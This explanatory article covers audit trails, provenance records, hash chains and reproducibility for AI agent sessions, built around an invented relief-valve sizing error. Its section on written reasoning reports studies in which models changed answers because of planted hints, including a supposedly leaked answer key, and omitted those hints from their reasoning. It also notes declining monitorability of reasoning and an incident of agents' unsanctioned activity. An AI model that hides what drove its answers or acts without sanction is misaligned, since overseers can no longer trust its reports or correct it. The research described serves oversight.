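# Complete but unreadable audit trails: provenance records for AI-assisted decisions

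## Logs, audit trails and the people who read them

When people use an AI system to do engineering work or reach a decision, the software running it can record almost everything, including each instruction, each answer and each file the system opened or changed. Organisations keep these records so that a reviewer who was not there can check the work later. The reviewer may be a checking engineer, an auditor, an inspector, an accident investigator or a court. The practice is much older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from computer security, but AI has increased the amount of material. An AI system can produce a record longer than most books in an afternoon, and a reviewer may be unable to find the facts they need even when the record contains all of them.

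### Four kinds of record

A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes automatically, so it can exist without anyone having decided who will read it. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a log as a set of entries, each with information about one event, and an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset. It lists uses ranging from tuning a network's performance to investigating malicious activity.

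An audit trail is a log kept so that someone else can later reconstruct and judge the work: what happened, who did it and when. The difference shows in two entries of the NIST glossary. NIST's *audit log* is a chronological record of system activities. For an audit trail, NIST adds that the record must be "sufficient" for a reader to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from start to result. The same file can therefore be an adequate audit trail for one question and a mere log for another. (The glossary is not consistent on this. An older definition on the same page makes an audit trail simply a record of who used a system and what they did there.)

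In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) discuss large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and agents. They want approvals, waivers and the reasons for them kept in the same record as the technical events, because in many organisations those decisions survive only in email threads. They also want the record to be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration can be detected.

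A provenance record shows which inputs, actions and people an output came from. It is organised by dependence, whereas a log is organised by time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, strictly separates dependence from time: events have timestamps, but the fact that one step followed another never counts as a link between them.

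An evidence pack is an indexed set of records selected and given to a reviewer to support specific claims. A claim is a statement in the final output that the reviewer must accept or reject. The pack can supply material for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Software can write a log automatically, but making an evidence pack requires choosing which claims matter and which records are relevant to them.

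Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant to convert a spreadsheet of temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and then writes in an email that the hottest reading was 182 °C.

| Record | What it holds in this case |
|---|---|
| Log | 09:14:02 opened readings_F; 09:14:05 ran the conversion script; 09:14:06 saved readings_C |
| Audit trail | The same entries, with the engineer's name, the assistant's version and the engineer's permission to run the script, kept for as long as the firm may have to answer for the work |
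| Provenance record | readings_C came from readings_F by way of the conversion script, which the assistant ran for the engineer |
| Evidence pack | For the claim "the hottest reading was 182 °C": the original readings in descending order, with 360 °F at the top, and the line of the script that converts them |

The distinctions matter mainly when the log is long, since anyone could read a log with three entries and work out the rest.

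### The W3C PROV model

The most widely used vocabulary for provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A PROV agent may be a person, an organisation or a running program, so the word is broader there than in "AI agent". The temperature conversion takes three lines in PROV's notation:

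```
used(conversion, readings_F)
wasGeneratedBy(readings_C, conversion)
wasAssociatedWith(conversion, assistant)
```

The first line links the activity to its input, the second links the output to the activity, and the third assigns the activity to the assistant. Another line, `actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, engineer)`, would record a delegation, which means the engineer keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

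An entity in W3C's provenance model has "fixed aspects", so a thing that changes can count as more than one entity. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, where the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities. By the same reasoning, two revisions of a data sheet are two entities, and a useful provenance record identifies which revision a calculation used.

PROV also distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the activity of painting used that colour, but the painting does not derive from it. The standard does not specify when a derivation holds, so whoever makes the record has to decide. Software can automatically log that a program opened a file, but determining whether the file shaped the result takes judgement or an experiment. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction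 for AI agents. The software around the agent can record "used" and "generated" links directly, but a person or another model has to infer dependence, for instance by changing an input and replaying the run.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to AI agents. It adds types for the agent, each tool it runs and each call to a model, and records the prompt and response as entities. It was tried on a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model helps to choose a control setting for each printed layer and each choice feeds into the next. The resulting graph connects every decision to the model's response, the prompt and the sensor data behind it, so a user can query where a wrong value entered and what it later affected. The preliminary evaluation demonstrated such queries but did not test how well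 reviewers do with them. The live link from the sensors to the simulation did not yet exist.

### What an agent session contains

An agent session is one run in which an AI model works through many steps, calling tools and changing files. It begins when a person gives an instruction. The model replies with text or with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, searches a folder or runs a command. The surrounding software checks whether the request is permitted, carries it out if so, and passes the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A step is one recorded action in the session, such as a tool call with its result.

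Claude Code, a programming agent, is a useful example because its maker, Anthropic, documents its session records in detail. Anthropic describes a session as a saved conversation tied to a project directory. Each session's record has four main parts.

According to Anthropic's overview, the program writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's computer. Anthropic adds elsewhere that this file records anything that passes through a tool, including the contents of other files. This is largely why session logs grow so long. An agent that opens a forty-page specification to find one number may put all forty pages into the record.

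Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before every edit so that the user can rewind to an earlier state. But according to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo changes that a shell command made to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation.

For each tool call, the program can log whether the answer was "accept" or "reject" and where that answer came from. If a user clicks "yes" once at the terminal, the event lists the user as the source. If the user chooses "yes, and don't ask again", later calls of that kind are logged with the source "config". The same label covers company policy, command-line settings and tools that count as inherently safe, and Anthropic says the event does not indicate which of them applied. A session with hundreds of accepted tool calls may therefore contain only a handful of human decisions. For Cowork, its agent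 for office work, Anthropic lists similar outcomes, namely approval by the user, rejection by the user and automatic action under existing permissions.

An organisation may also hold a second, less detailed record of the same session. Claude Code can export its events to a central monitoring system, where an administrator can retrieve all the events that follow from one prompt by their shared identifier. By default, the export leaves out the text of prompts and responses. Anthropic states that current versions of Cowork also export only metadata unless an administrator switches content capture on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a vendor-neutral attempt to standardise the names of such events, still has the status "development" and also makes message content an opt-in field. Of two firms that both say they log their agents, one may therefore hold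 the full text of every session while the other holds only a list of timed actions with their durations and costs.

### What reviewers do with a record

Reviewers use a record to reconstruct events, check a result, assign responsibility or contest a decision, and the record has to meet different requirements for each.

To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs to know the order and times of events and the versions in use. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank has to establish which version of the model answered the customer, with which instructions and settings, who had approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information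 is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email.

Checking a result can require much less than the full history of a session. A checking engineer who doubts a number needs the inputs and the method that produced it, but a list in time order doesn't show which entries those are.

To assign responsibility, a reviewer has to know what people did with the AI system's output as well as what the system did. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a clinic's software drafts visit notes, and follow-up of abnormal test results becomes less reliable. The clinic then needs to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any edits, which reflects both the clinicians and their working conditions. Blame also usually depends on whether the outcome would have been different without a particular component's message. Wang and colleagues point out that a log cannot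 establish this, only that the component produced the message.

People who contest a decision are often outsiders to it, such as rejected job applicants. An article in TechTarget, a trade publication, uses the example of hiring software that interviews candidates and sends a summary to a recruiter. An ordinary audit trail can show that the recruiter rejected a candidate on a given day. To challenge the rejection, the candidate needs to know what the recruiter saw, what the summary left out and which rule the recruiter applied. The article calls a record of these details a "decision trail". The AI system itself would not log some of them, especially what was on the recruiter's screen and what the recruiter checked.

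### An invented example: resizing a relief valve

The following case and its numbers are invented. A pressure relief valve protects a vessel by opening to let gas escape when the pressure inside passes a set limit. The opening has to be large enough to release gas at the rate needed in the worst foreseeable upset. An engineer asks an AI agent to resize the valve on one vessel and write a memo with the result.

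The session runs to 400 steps and involves 60 files. Its log comes to 2 million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The memo makes three claims:

1. The required area is 780 mm².
2. The chosen valve, with an area of 830 mm², is large enough.
3. The pressure loss in the pipe leading to the valve is within its limit.

At step 37 the agent read an outdated composition sheet, the document that lists which gases are in the stream. The old sheet gives the gas a molecular weight of 44, but the current value is 36. The agent used 44 in the sizing calculation.

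The effect is easy to work out. The mass of gas that passes through each square millimetre of opening in a second is the gas's density times its speed. With pressure, temperature and everything else fixed, density rises in proportion to the molecular weight M, while the speed at the narrowest point falls as one over its square root. The product therefore varies as √M, and the area required for a given mass flow varies as 1/√M. The correct figure is

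780 mm² × √(44/36) ≈ 862 mm².

According to the memo, the valve has about 6% to spare, but it is about 4% too small. The first claim is therefore false, and the second fails because it depends on the first.

The log contains every fact a reviewer needs to find this error. It has the text and revision number of the old sheet, and the calculation with 44 among its inputs. It also has the text of the current sheet, because the agent opened that file much later to copy an equipment number into the memo. Someone who knew to compare the two sheets could confirm the error in a few minutes. In PROV's terms, the two revisions are separate entities, and the calculation used the wrong one.

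The engineer read the memo and approved it after 11 minutes. The audit trail contains that approval too, with a name and a time.

The engineer responsible for the valve approved it with the log at hand, although the log contains enough information to prove that the valve is too small. The engineer had no way to trace the figure of 780 mm² back to step 37 in the time available, and a longer log would not have helped.

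## Completeness: what a full record holds and what it leaves out

A record is complete when it holds every event that a stated list or purpose requires, so whether the 400-step log of the relief-valve session is complete depends on what the reviewer wants it for.

| What the record is for | What it has to hold | The relief-valve record |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the agent's actions | Every tool call with its result | Complete |
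| Recalculating the 780 mm² | The calculation, its inputs and the source of each input | Complete |
| Explaining why the agent used the outdated sheet | Whatever led the model to that file | Uncertain, even if the log includes the model's written reasoning |
| Judging the engineer's approval | What the engineer opened, compared and doubted | Incomplete: it holds a name and a time |

Deciding which records a purpose requires takes judgement. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, as discussed in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), divide an automated decision process into stages, such as commissioning and model building, and work out which records each stage needs. They want the resulting information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible in context, so a record can also hold too much. *Record Sufficiency* sets a narrower test for individual decisions, requiring that a reader be able to understand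 the decision from one record made when the decision was issued. The valve log fails this test even though it includes every step. The old molecular weight is at step 37, the current one is in a file that the agent opened much later, and the approval comes after both.

An archive built for one purpose may be incomplete for another. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) examines how much of past experiments an analyst can reconstruct from the files of scanning probe microscopes, which map a surface with a fine tip. The archive covers about 1,828 hours of measurement from 2023 to 2026. Facilities usually keep the original data files, timestamps and instrument settings, but detailed sample histories often stay with the scientists who brought the samples. Such an archive can be nearly complete for a study of how people used the instrument but have large gaps for a study of the material.

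### The argument for recording everything

One response to such gaps is to stop choosing and record everything. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which events will matter.
2. Storage is cheap, so it costs almost nothing to keep an event that turns out to be irrelevant.
3. Anyone who selects what to keep can leave out whatever would embarrass them.

Therefore, the system should record every event and keep it.

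The relief valve supports the first premise. At step 37 the agent opened a file, one of 60 in the session, and an engineer choosing at that moment which steps to keep would have had no reason to keep that step. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a standard format for recording agents' reasoning, compares such a record to a flight recorder. Investigators cannot analyse an accident properly without one, even though it plays no part in flying the aircraft.

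A flight recorder, however, stores only the measurements that people chose beforehand. Similarly, an agent's log of "everything" contains only the events that the logging software detects, and a programmer decided what it should detect. Claude Code's file snapshots, for example, can miss changes that a shell command made. If nobody knows in advance what will matter, the log's designers may have left out something that does.

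People rarely know in advance which event will matter, but they often know which kind. An engineer sizing a relief valve, for example, can predict that a reviewer will ask where the molecular weight came from. Ojewale and colleagues propose a list of the kinds of events to record at each stage of a language model's life. For training, the list includes the dataset version and the approvals for its use. For a system in operation, it includes the prompts, the settings and the people who may change them. They want enough detail for a reviewer to tell when a change in configuration plausibly explains a change in results, and they explicitly do not try to preserve "every low-level knob".

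The second premise is true of disk space. At roughly four characters per token, the valve log's 2 million tokens take up about 8 megabytes, and a thousand such sessions would fit on a cheap memory stick. Privacy and searching are larger problems than storage.

To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs contain as little personal or sensitive content as possible and favour metadata over raw text. They also warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users. Limiting content conflicts with recording everything. A metadata-only log would show that the agent opened a file at step 37, but would not contain the figure of 44.

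They compromise by putting a hash and a redacted summary in the main log, with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people may open. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's content and that can be used to identify the file. If the firm had kept both revisions of the composition sheet, a reviewer could match the hash to the old revision and see that the agent had read it. The reviewer would still need the fuller log to confirm that the agent took the 44 from that revision.

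Ojewale and colleagues expect that a system in continuous use can generate millions of records, and they say that accountability then requires tools to summarise and filter them and to flag anomalies. An irrelevant entry takes almost no resources to record, but it adds work each time a reviewer, or a reviewer's software, has to rule it out.

The third premise is the hardest to answer. A firm that chooses which logs to keep after an accident has a conflict of interest, and a rule to keep everything removes that choice. But staff can still switch off content capture or settle a sensitive matter by telephone. Integrity checks such as hash chains cannot detect these omissions, because they show only that the timeline is complete relative to the stored log, and an event that was never recorded does not break the chain.

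A very full record can also help someone hide a fact. A firm that hands over all 2 million tokens has disclosed the outdated composition sheet without making it likely that anyone will notice it.

Another remedy for selective record-keeping is to have someone other than the recorder decide in advance what the record must contain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sector-specific profiles, which might, for instance, require a recorded approval before any deployment of a high-risk system. A reviewer can check a log against such a profile and see that the approval is missing, which gives the word "complete" a definite meaning it would otherwise lack.

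The three premises justify keeping a wide log under restricted access, particularly where a dispute may arise years later, but they don't show that the people who receive the log will be able to use it.

### Records designed for audit

Supporters of full records propose auditability, which is a better standard than saving every log. Under this principle, which has become common in guidance for AI agents, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. More demanding versions also cover the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved documents influenced its decisions.

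Ojewale and colleagues define separate record types for human decisions: an approval, a waiver of a normal control, and an attestation, which is a formal statement about something such as licensing or the completeness of testing. Each record includes the person who decided, the reason or statement, the systems it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. In their small prototype, a command-line tool prompts for these fields. The valve approval would then include at least a sentence on why the engineer thought the valve acceptable. As with any log, people would still have to work out what caused what.

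*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists "audit opacity" among seven threats from agents in business use. Audit opacity means that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, under whose authority, on what data and with what outcome. Tallam traces it to the habit of treating audit as a form of logging. Programmers write log entries to help themselves find faults, and each piece of code records whatever its author thought useful.

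In the proposed architecture, a central policy component rules on each action that an agent proposes. (Tallam calls this component the "reasoning plane", but it is policy software and separate from the reasoning of the AI model.) Four existing systems, which control the network, identities, devices and data, then enforce the ruling. Every ruling produces one evidence record, and each of the four systems adds a note on whether it did its part. Tallam calls the result "complete by construction", since it doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to write a log entry. The evidence record for an action *a* has six parts:

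e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

- Π is the full chain of delegation, from the person who set the task to the agent that acted.
- D(a) is the ruling, which may allow the action or intervene, for example by pausing it, narrowing the agent's permissions or escalating to a person.
- C is the set of policy clauses behind the ruling.
- R is the set of notes from the four enforcing systems.
- χ is a set of identifiers that link the record to related ones.
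- μ is a cryptographic seal that makes later alteration detectable.

Tallam also addresses the common situation in which some records are unavailable, perhaps because another company holds them. Let E be the full set of records and E′ the part that a reviewer has. The reviewer needs a method, Rec(E′), that returns a range of possible behaviour. This range must always include what the agent actually did, and it must never widen as more records arrive:

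if E′ ⊆ E″, then Rec(E′) ⊇ Rec(E″).

An investigator with half the records could then work out the maximum possible damage, though not exactly what happened. This requires the investigator to be able to tell a missing record from a period when the agent did nothing. Tallam's test implementation met both conditions on all 1,000 synthetic workflows. Tallam argues for the design's main guarantees but doesn't formally prove them, and leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

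The design is a convincing answer to audit opacity in Tallam's sense. A reviewer could establish who acted, with what authority, on which data and under which policy. The relief-valve error is a different kind of problem, because the agent presumably had permission to open the composition sheet, run the calculation and write the memo. The architecture would produce sealed, accurate records of these permitted actions, and the valve would still be about 4% too small. Tallam accepts this limit and treats an inaccurate summary, for instance, as a model quality problem that the architecture does not address.

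If the firm had added a policy clause forbidding calculations from superseded documents, the architecture might have stopped the agent at step 37. Such clauses would catch only errors that someone had foreseen, which is the problem raised by the first premise of the argument for recording everything. Tallam also leaves each firm to decide where to store the records, how long to keep them and how people query them. The engineer had difficulty querying the valve log.

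### Written reasoning and what drove the answer

Even a log of every action may not show why the agent opened the outdated sheet. If the log also included the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer or act, a reviewer could look there for the reason.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as complete if it captures all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer. In a faithful case, this information passes from the prompt into the written reasoning and from there to the answer. If some of it reaches the answer without passing through the reasoning, the reasoning leaves out a cause, however long it is. The reasoning can even lead logically to the right answer without having produced it. To detect this, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

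Chen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it on more models. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

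Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models.

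These rates depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier experiment, and Young notes that more explicit wording of the hints may have raised the figures. A second way of judging the same responses, with keyword rules and a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But by either method, every model sometimes changed its answer because of a hint and left the hint out of its reasoning.

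Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen that answer before. If this pattern holds outside multiple-choice tests, it is a problem for engineering work, where a senior colleague's opinion and a figure from an earlier run are ordinary influences.

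Another of Young's results supports keeping the reasoning text. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. A firm that stores only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

Hint tests have a built-in limit, which is that they detect only influences that the experimenter planted. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, take a different approach and measure how much each step of reasoning contributed. They stop the model partway, let it continue many times from that point and count how often it reaches its original final answer. If V(s) is that probability given the text so far, *s*, and Q(s, a) is the probability after the model adds step *a*, then the contribution of the step is

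A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included a remark about a possible mistake in the setup and a later one about possibly having misplaced a particular point. The two remarks read alike, but the first did not change the probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other AI models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on responses with wrong answers but remained far from it on responses with right ones. This partly helps reviewers, who mostly want to find errors, but they don't know beforehand whether a response's answer is wrong. The models that produced the reasoning were small, and the problems were mainly mathematical.

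The direct measurement takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step, so applying their procedure to the 400 steps of the valve session would require 20,000 partial reruns. They also found that the outcome was often largely settled before the reasoning began. In 61% of responses from their smallest model with extended reasoning on, the correct answer was more likely than not at every step.

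The newest models may put less of their reasoning into text. If a model reasons internally, a log can hold every word it wrote and still contain no reason for a decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects recent statements from developers about how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in this ability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said that the model can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra is designed to do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google DeepMind called this kind of oversight "more challenging" for Gemini 4 Argon than for earlier models, but described the text as still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most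 powerful models.

Access to the raw text is another obstacle. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reason to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it. They propose giving qualified outsiders access and having developers report how readable and faithful the text is. None of the three companies currently reports all five indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend.

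Written reasoning is still useful as evidence. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A model can omit some influences from its reasoning and still reveal a harmful plan. For the relief valve, a reviewer can treat the reasoning as a source of leads and check each one against the files. The inputs are enough to prove that 780 mm² is wrong, but the agent's reason for choosing the old sheet matters for preventing the next error and for deciding who or what was at fault.

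### What an approval records

Records of human decisions have the same gap. The audit trail of the valve session shows that a named engineer approved the memo after 11 minutes. The engineer may have spent that time repeating the calculation with a molecular weight of 44, which would have confirmed the agent's arithmetic and missed the error, or may have glanced at the 6% margin and then taken a phone call. The log entry would be the same in either case, because it records the approval but not what the engineer saw or weighed.

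Some research groups have started to keep more than this. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on films of nanoparticles at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Over more than 50 active hours in total, one scientist directed AI agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The group kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. Afterwards, an AI auditor used the transcripts to reconstruct who had proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action.

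The auditor extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in two independent passes. If only one pass found an item, two of three further checks had to confirm it. The auditor then linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, again using a two-out-of-three vote. Between 44% and 52% of all decisions drew on another participant's input, as did 52% to 62% of the scientist's own decisions. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text by token count but made about a third of the decisions on proposed ideas. A reviewer interested in human judgement would therefore be looking for a small part of a very long transcript.

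In one case, the scientist asked for a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist later noticed in a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid and wrote to the agents about it. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. Unlike the valve engineer, who only had to click, the scientist had to describe the problem to get it fixed, so the transcript preserves what the scientist saw.

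The reconstruction is less reliable for a single decision than for totals. Luthra and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached only 0.47 when labelling the main intent of a message, such as whether it was an idea or a decision, on a sample that deliberately included hard cases. The auditor's agreement with these annotators was 0.44 and 0.48.

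Raters checked whole chains of events, including who deserved credit for each step. Two AI models from another company confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains, and a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86%. Counting only the chains that both models confirmed lowers the share of decisions that drew on others' input from 42–52% to 37–46%, so the overall pattern holds. But an accident investigator has to know whether a particular engineer relied on a particular document, and errors that barely change an average could still lead to the wrong conclusion in that case.

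Luthra and colleagues say they inferred the agents' corrections of their own errors from observable events, not from internal reasoning. Their results also come from a single scientist at one instrument. That scientist could open scripts and figures in a browser, and a transcript of messages does not show what someone looked at there unless they mention it. Investigators also cannot count on recovering the reasons for a decision later. Luthra and colleagues report that Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct past decisions from microscope records and could not fully recover the rationale.

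A firm could try to close the gap by recording the engineer's screen. The recording would show which files were open during the 11 minutes, but not how the engineer interpreted them, and it would involve the workplace surveillance that Ojewale and colleagues warn against. A required field for the reason is less intrusive, but people can fill it with a stock phrase or a justification they thought of afterwards. A more specific question would leave better evidence. If the approval form had asked which revision of the composition sheet the 780 mm² came from, the engineer would have had to look it up and might have found the newer revision. An empty or wrong answer would have given a later reviewer a place to start.

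## What a machine can check: alteration, reruns and proofs

Software can check whether anyone has altered the valve log and whether rerunning the calculation gives the same number. If a claim comes with a formal proof, software can also check that the proof is valid. These checks don't require anyone to understand the record, so its length hardly matters. However, software cannot tell from the log whether the engineer understood the memo.

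### Integrity and hash chains

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. The usual way to test this for a log is a hash chain. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, a change to a single character of the content produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of content with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each record also covers the previous hash:

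h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash depends on every record in the log.

A toy version, simple enough to work by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. For the first record, the previous hash is 0. The table applies this to four shortened records from the valve session. The last column shows what the hashes would be if someone later changed the molecular weight to 36 to make it look as if the agent had used the current composition sheet.

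| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Molecular weight | 44, later changed to 36 | 044 | 036 |
| 2. Required area | 780 | 088 | 032 |
| 3. Area of chosen valve | 830 | 446 | 054 |
| 4. Minutes until approval | 11 | 133 | 389 |

For record 2, for example, the original calculation is 7 × 44 + 780 = 1,088, which leaves 088.

If the editor changes only the 44, the stored hash is still 044 but the record now hashes to 036, and checking software reports the mismatch. If the editor corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to record 2, and so on to the end of the log. The toy function is far too weak for real use because an editor could also change the 780 to 836, which would restore the second hash to 088 and make the rest of the chain fit again. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

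A chain protects whatever the system wrote, true or false. If faulty software had logged a molecular weight of 36 while the agent used 44, the chain would preserve the false entry. An event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Someone can also remove records from the end without breaking the chain. Without record 4, the hashes 044, 088 and 446 still form a valid chain, but the session appears never to have been approved.

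The most serious gap is that whoever holds the log can rewrite it. A person who can write to the whole file can change 44 to 36, recalculate everything and store 036, 032, 054 and 389, which form a valid chain. A firm facing a lawsuit over the valve could do this to its own log.

Digital signatures help with part of this problem. A signer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature but not produce one. If the logging software signs the last hash with a key that the engineers do not hold, an engineer who rebuilds the chain cannot sign the new version, although the firm still can if it controls the key.

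To rule that out, the firm has to give the hash to an outsider before any dispute begins. It can send 133 to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the date and never needs to see the log. If the firm later produces a log ending in 389, it will have no stamp for that log from the day of the session. The same stamp exposes a log that someone has cut short. (A determined firm could prepare two logs that day, get both stamped and later show whichever suits it. A public list of stamps would at least reveal that there were two.)

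Anthropic makes a similar commitment when it reports software flaws to maintainers. On the dashboard described in *About this dashboard*, it publishes the hash of a report first and the text later, so that readers can check that the text has not changed in between. The hash does not guarantee that the content is sound. In November 2026, three of the dashboard's totals went down because Anthropic had found that many of its reported findings duplicated others.

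### Replaying, rerunning and asking again

Work is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result, or one within a stated tolerance. For an agent session, "repeat" can mean replaying the stored outputs, rerunning the code or asking the model again, and a match means something different in each case.

In a replay, the agent software takes the model's answers from the log instead of calling the model, and makes the same tool calls in the same order. A reviewer can use this to follow the session and to test whether the surrounding software still behaves as it did. A replay of the valve session would open the old composition sheet at step 37 every time, so a reviewer can't learn from it whether the model would choose that sheet again. When a session is instead restored from a saved checkpoint, the model continues live.

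Rerunning the code does not involve the model. The reviewer runs the sizing script on the recorded inputs and gets 780 mm², which confirms the arithmetic. Ordinary scientific code often fails this test. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, cite a study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. All of them listed the software they needed, and that software could still be installed. Only 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879, about 8%, reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

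Asking the model again means giving it the same instruction and files and letting it start over. Only this shows whether the result depended on a choice that could have gone another way. On a second run, the agent might open the current sheet and report 862 mm², and a reviewer would know from the disagreement that something needs attention. Agreement is weaker evidence, because whatever led the agent to the old sheet, perhaps a misleading file name, would probably lead it there again.

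### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice among them. The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score and the answer should be the same every time.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation to how servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it adds, the order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps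 more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums, so rounding can still affect them.

A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software splits up these sums. Berkowitz explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* that two identical prompts can therefore follow different numerical paths and end in different text. The differences in the scores are tiny and usually harmless. But when the two top-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token continues from a different text.

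The lab says reruns differ mainly because batch size varies with the load on the server. Servers that use ordinary processors instead of graphics chips have the same problem. A user's answer can thus depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment, which no log on the user's side will contain. The more familiar explanation was that a processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes the lab's objection that this order matters for hardly any of the operations in the usual calculations.

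The lab fixes this by rewriting the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change, and that all the outputs matched after it.

Small differences accumulate in a long session. If each of the valve session's 400 steps had an independent 1% chance of coming out differently, only 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, of reruns would match the original at every step. Setting a tolerance for the result is therefore more useful than comparing the text. A reviewer might accept any rerun whose required area falls within 1% of 780 mm², even if the agent words its memo differently.

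Someone who wants a fair comparison also has to pin, or hold fixed, everything that could affect the answer:

| What to pin | Why it matters for the valve |
|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor may have changed the model behind the same product name |
| Full prompt | It includes standing instructions that the engineer may never have seen |
| Retrieved documents | Someone may since have deleted the old composition sheet or replaced it |
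| Tool and library versions | A newer sizing program might use a revised formula |
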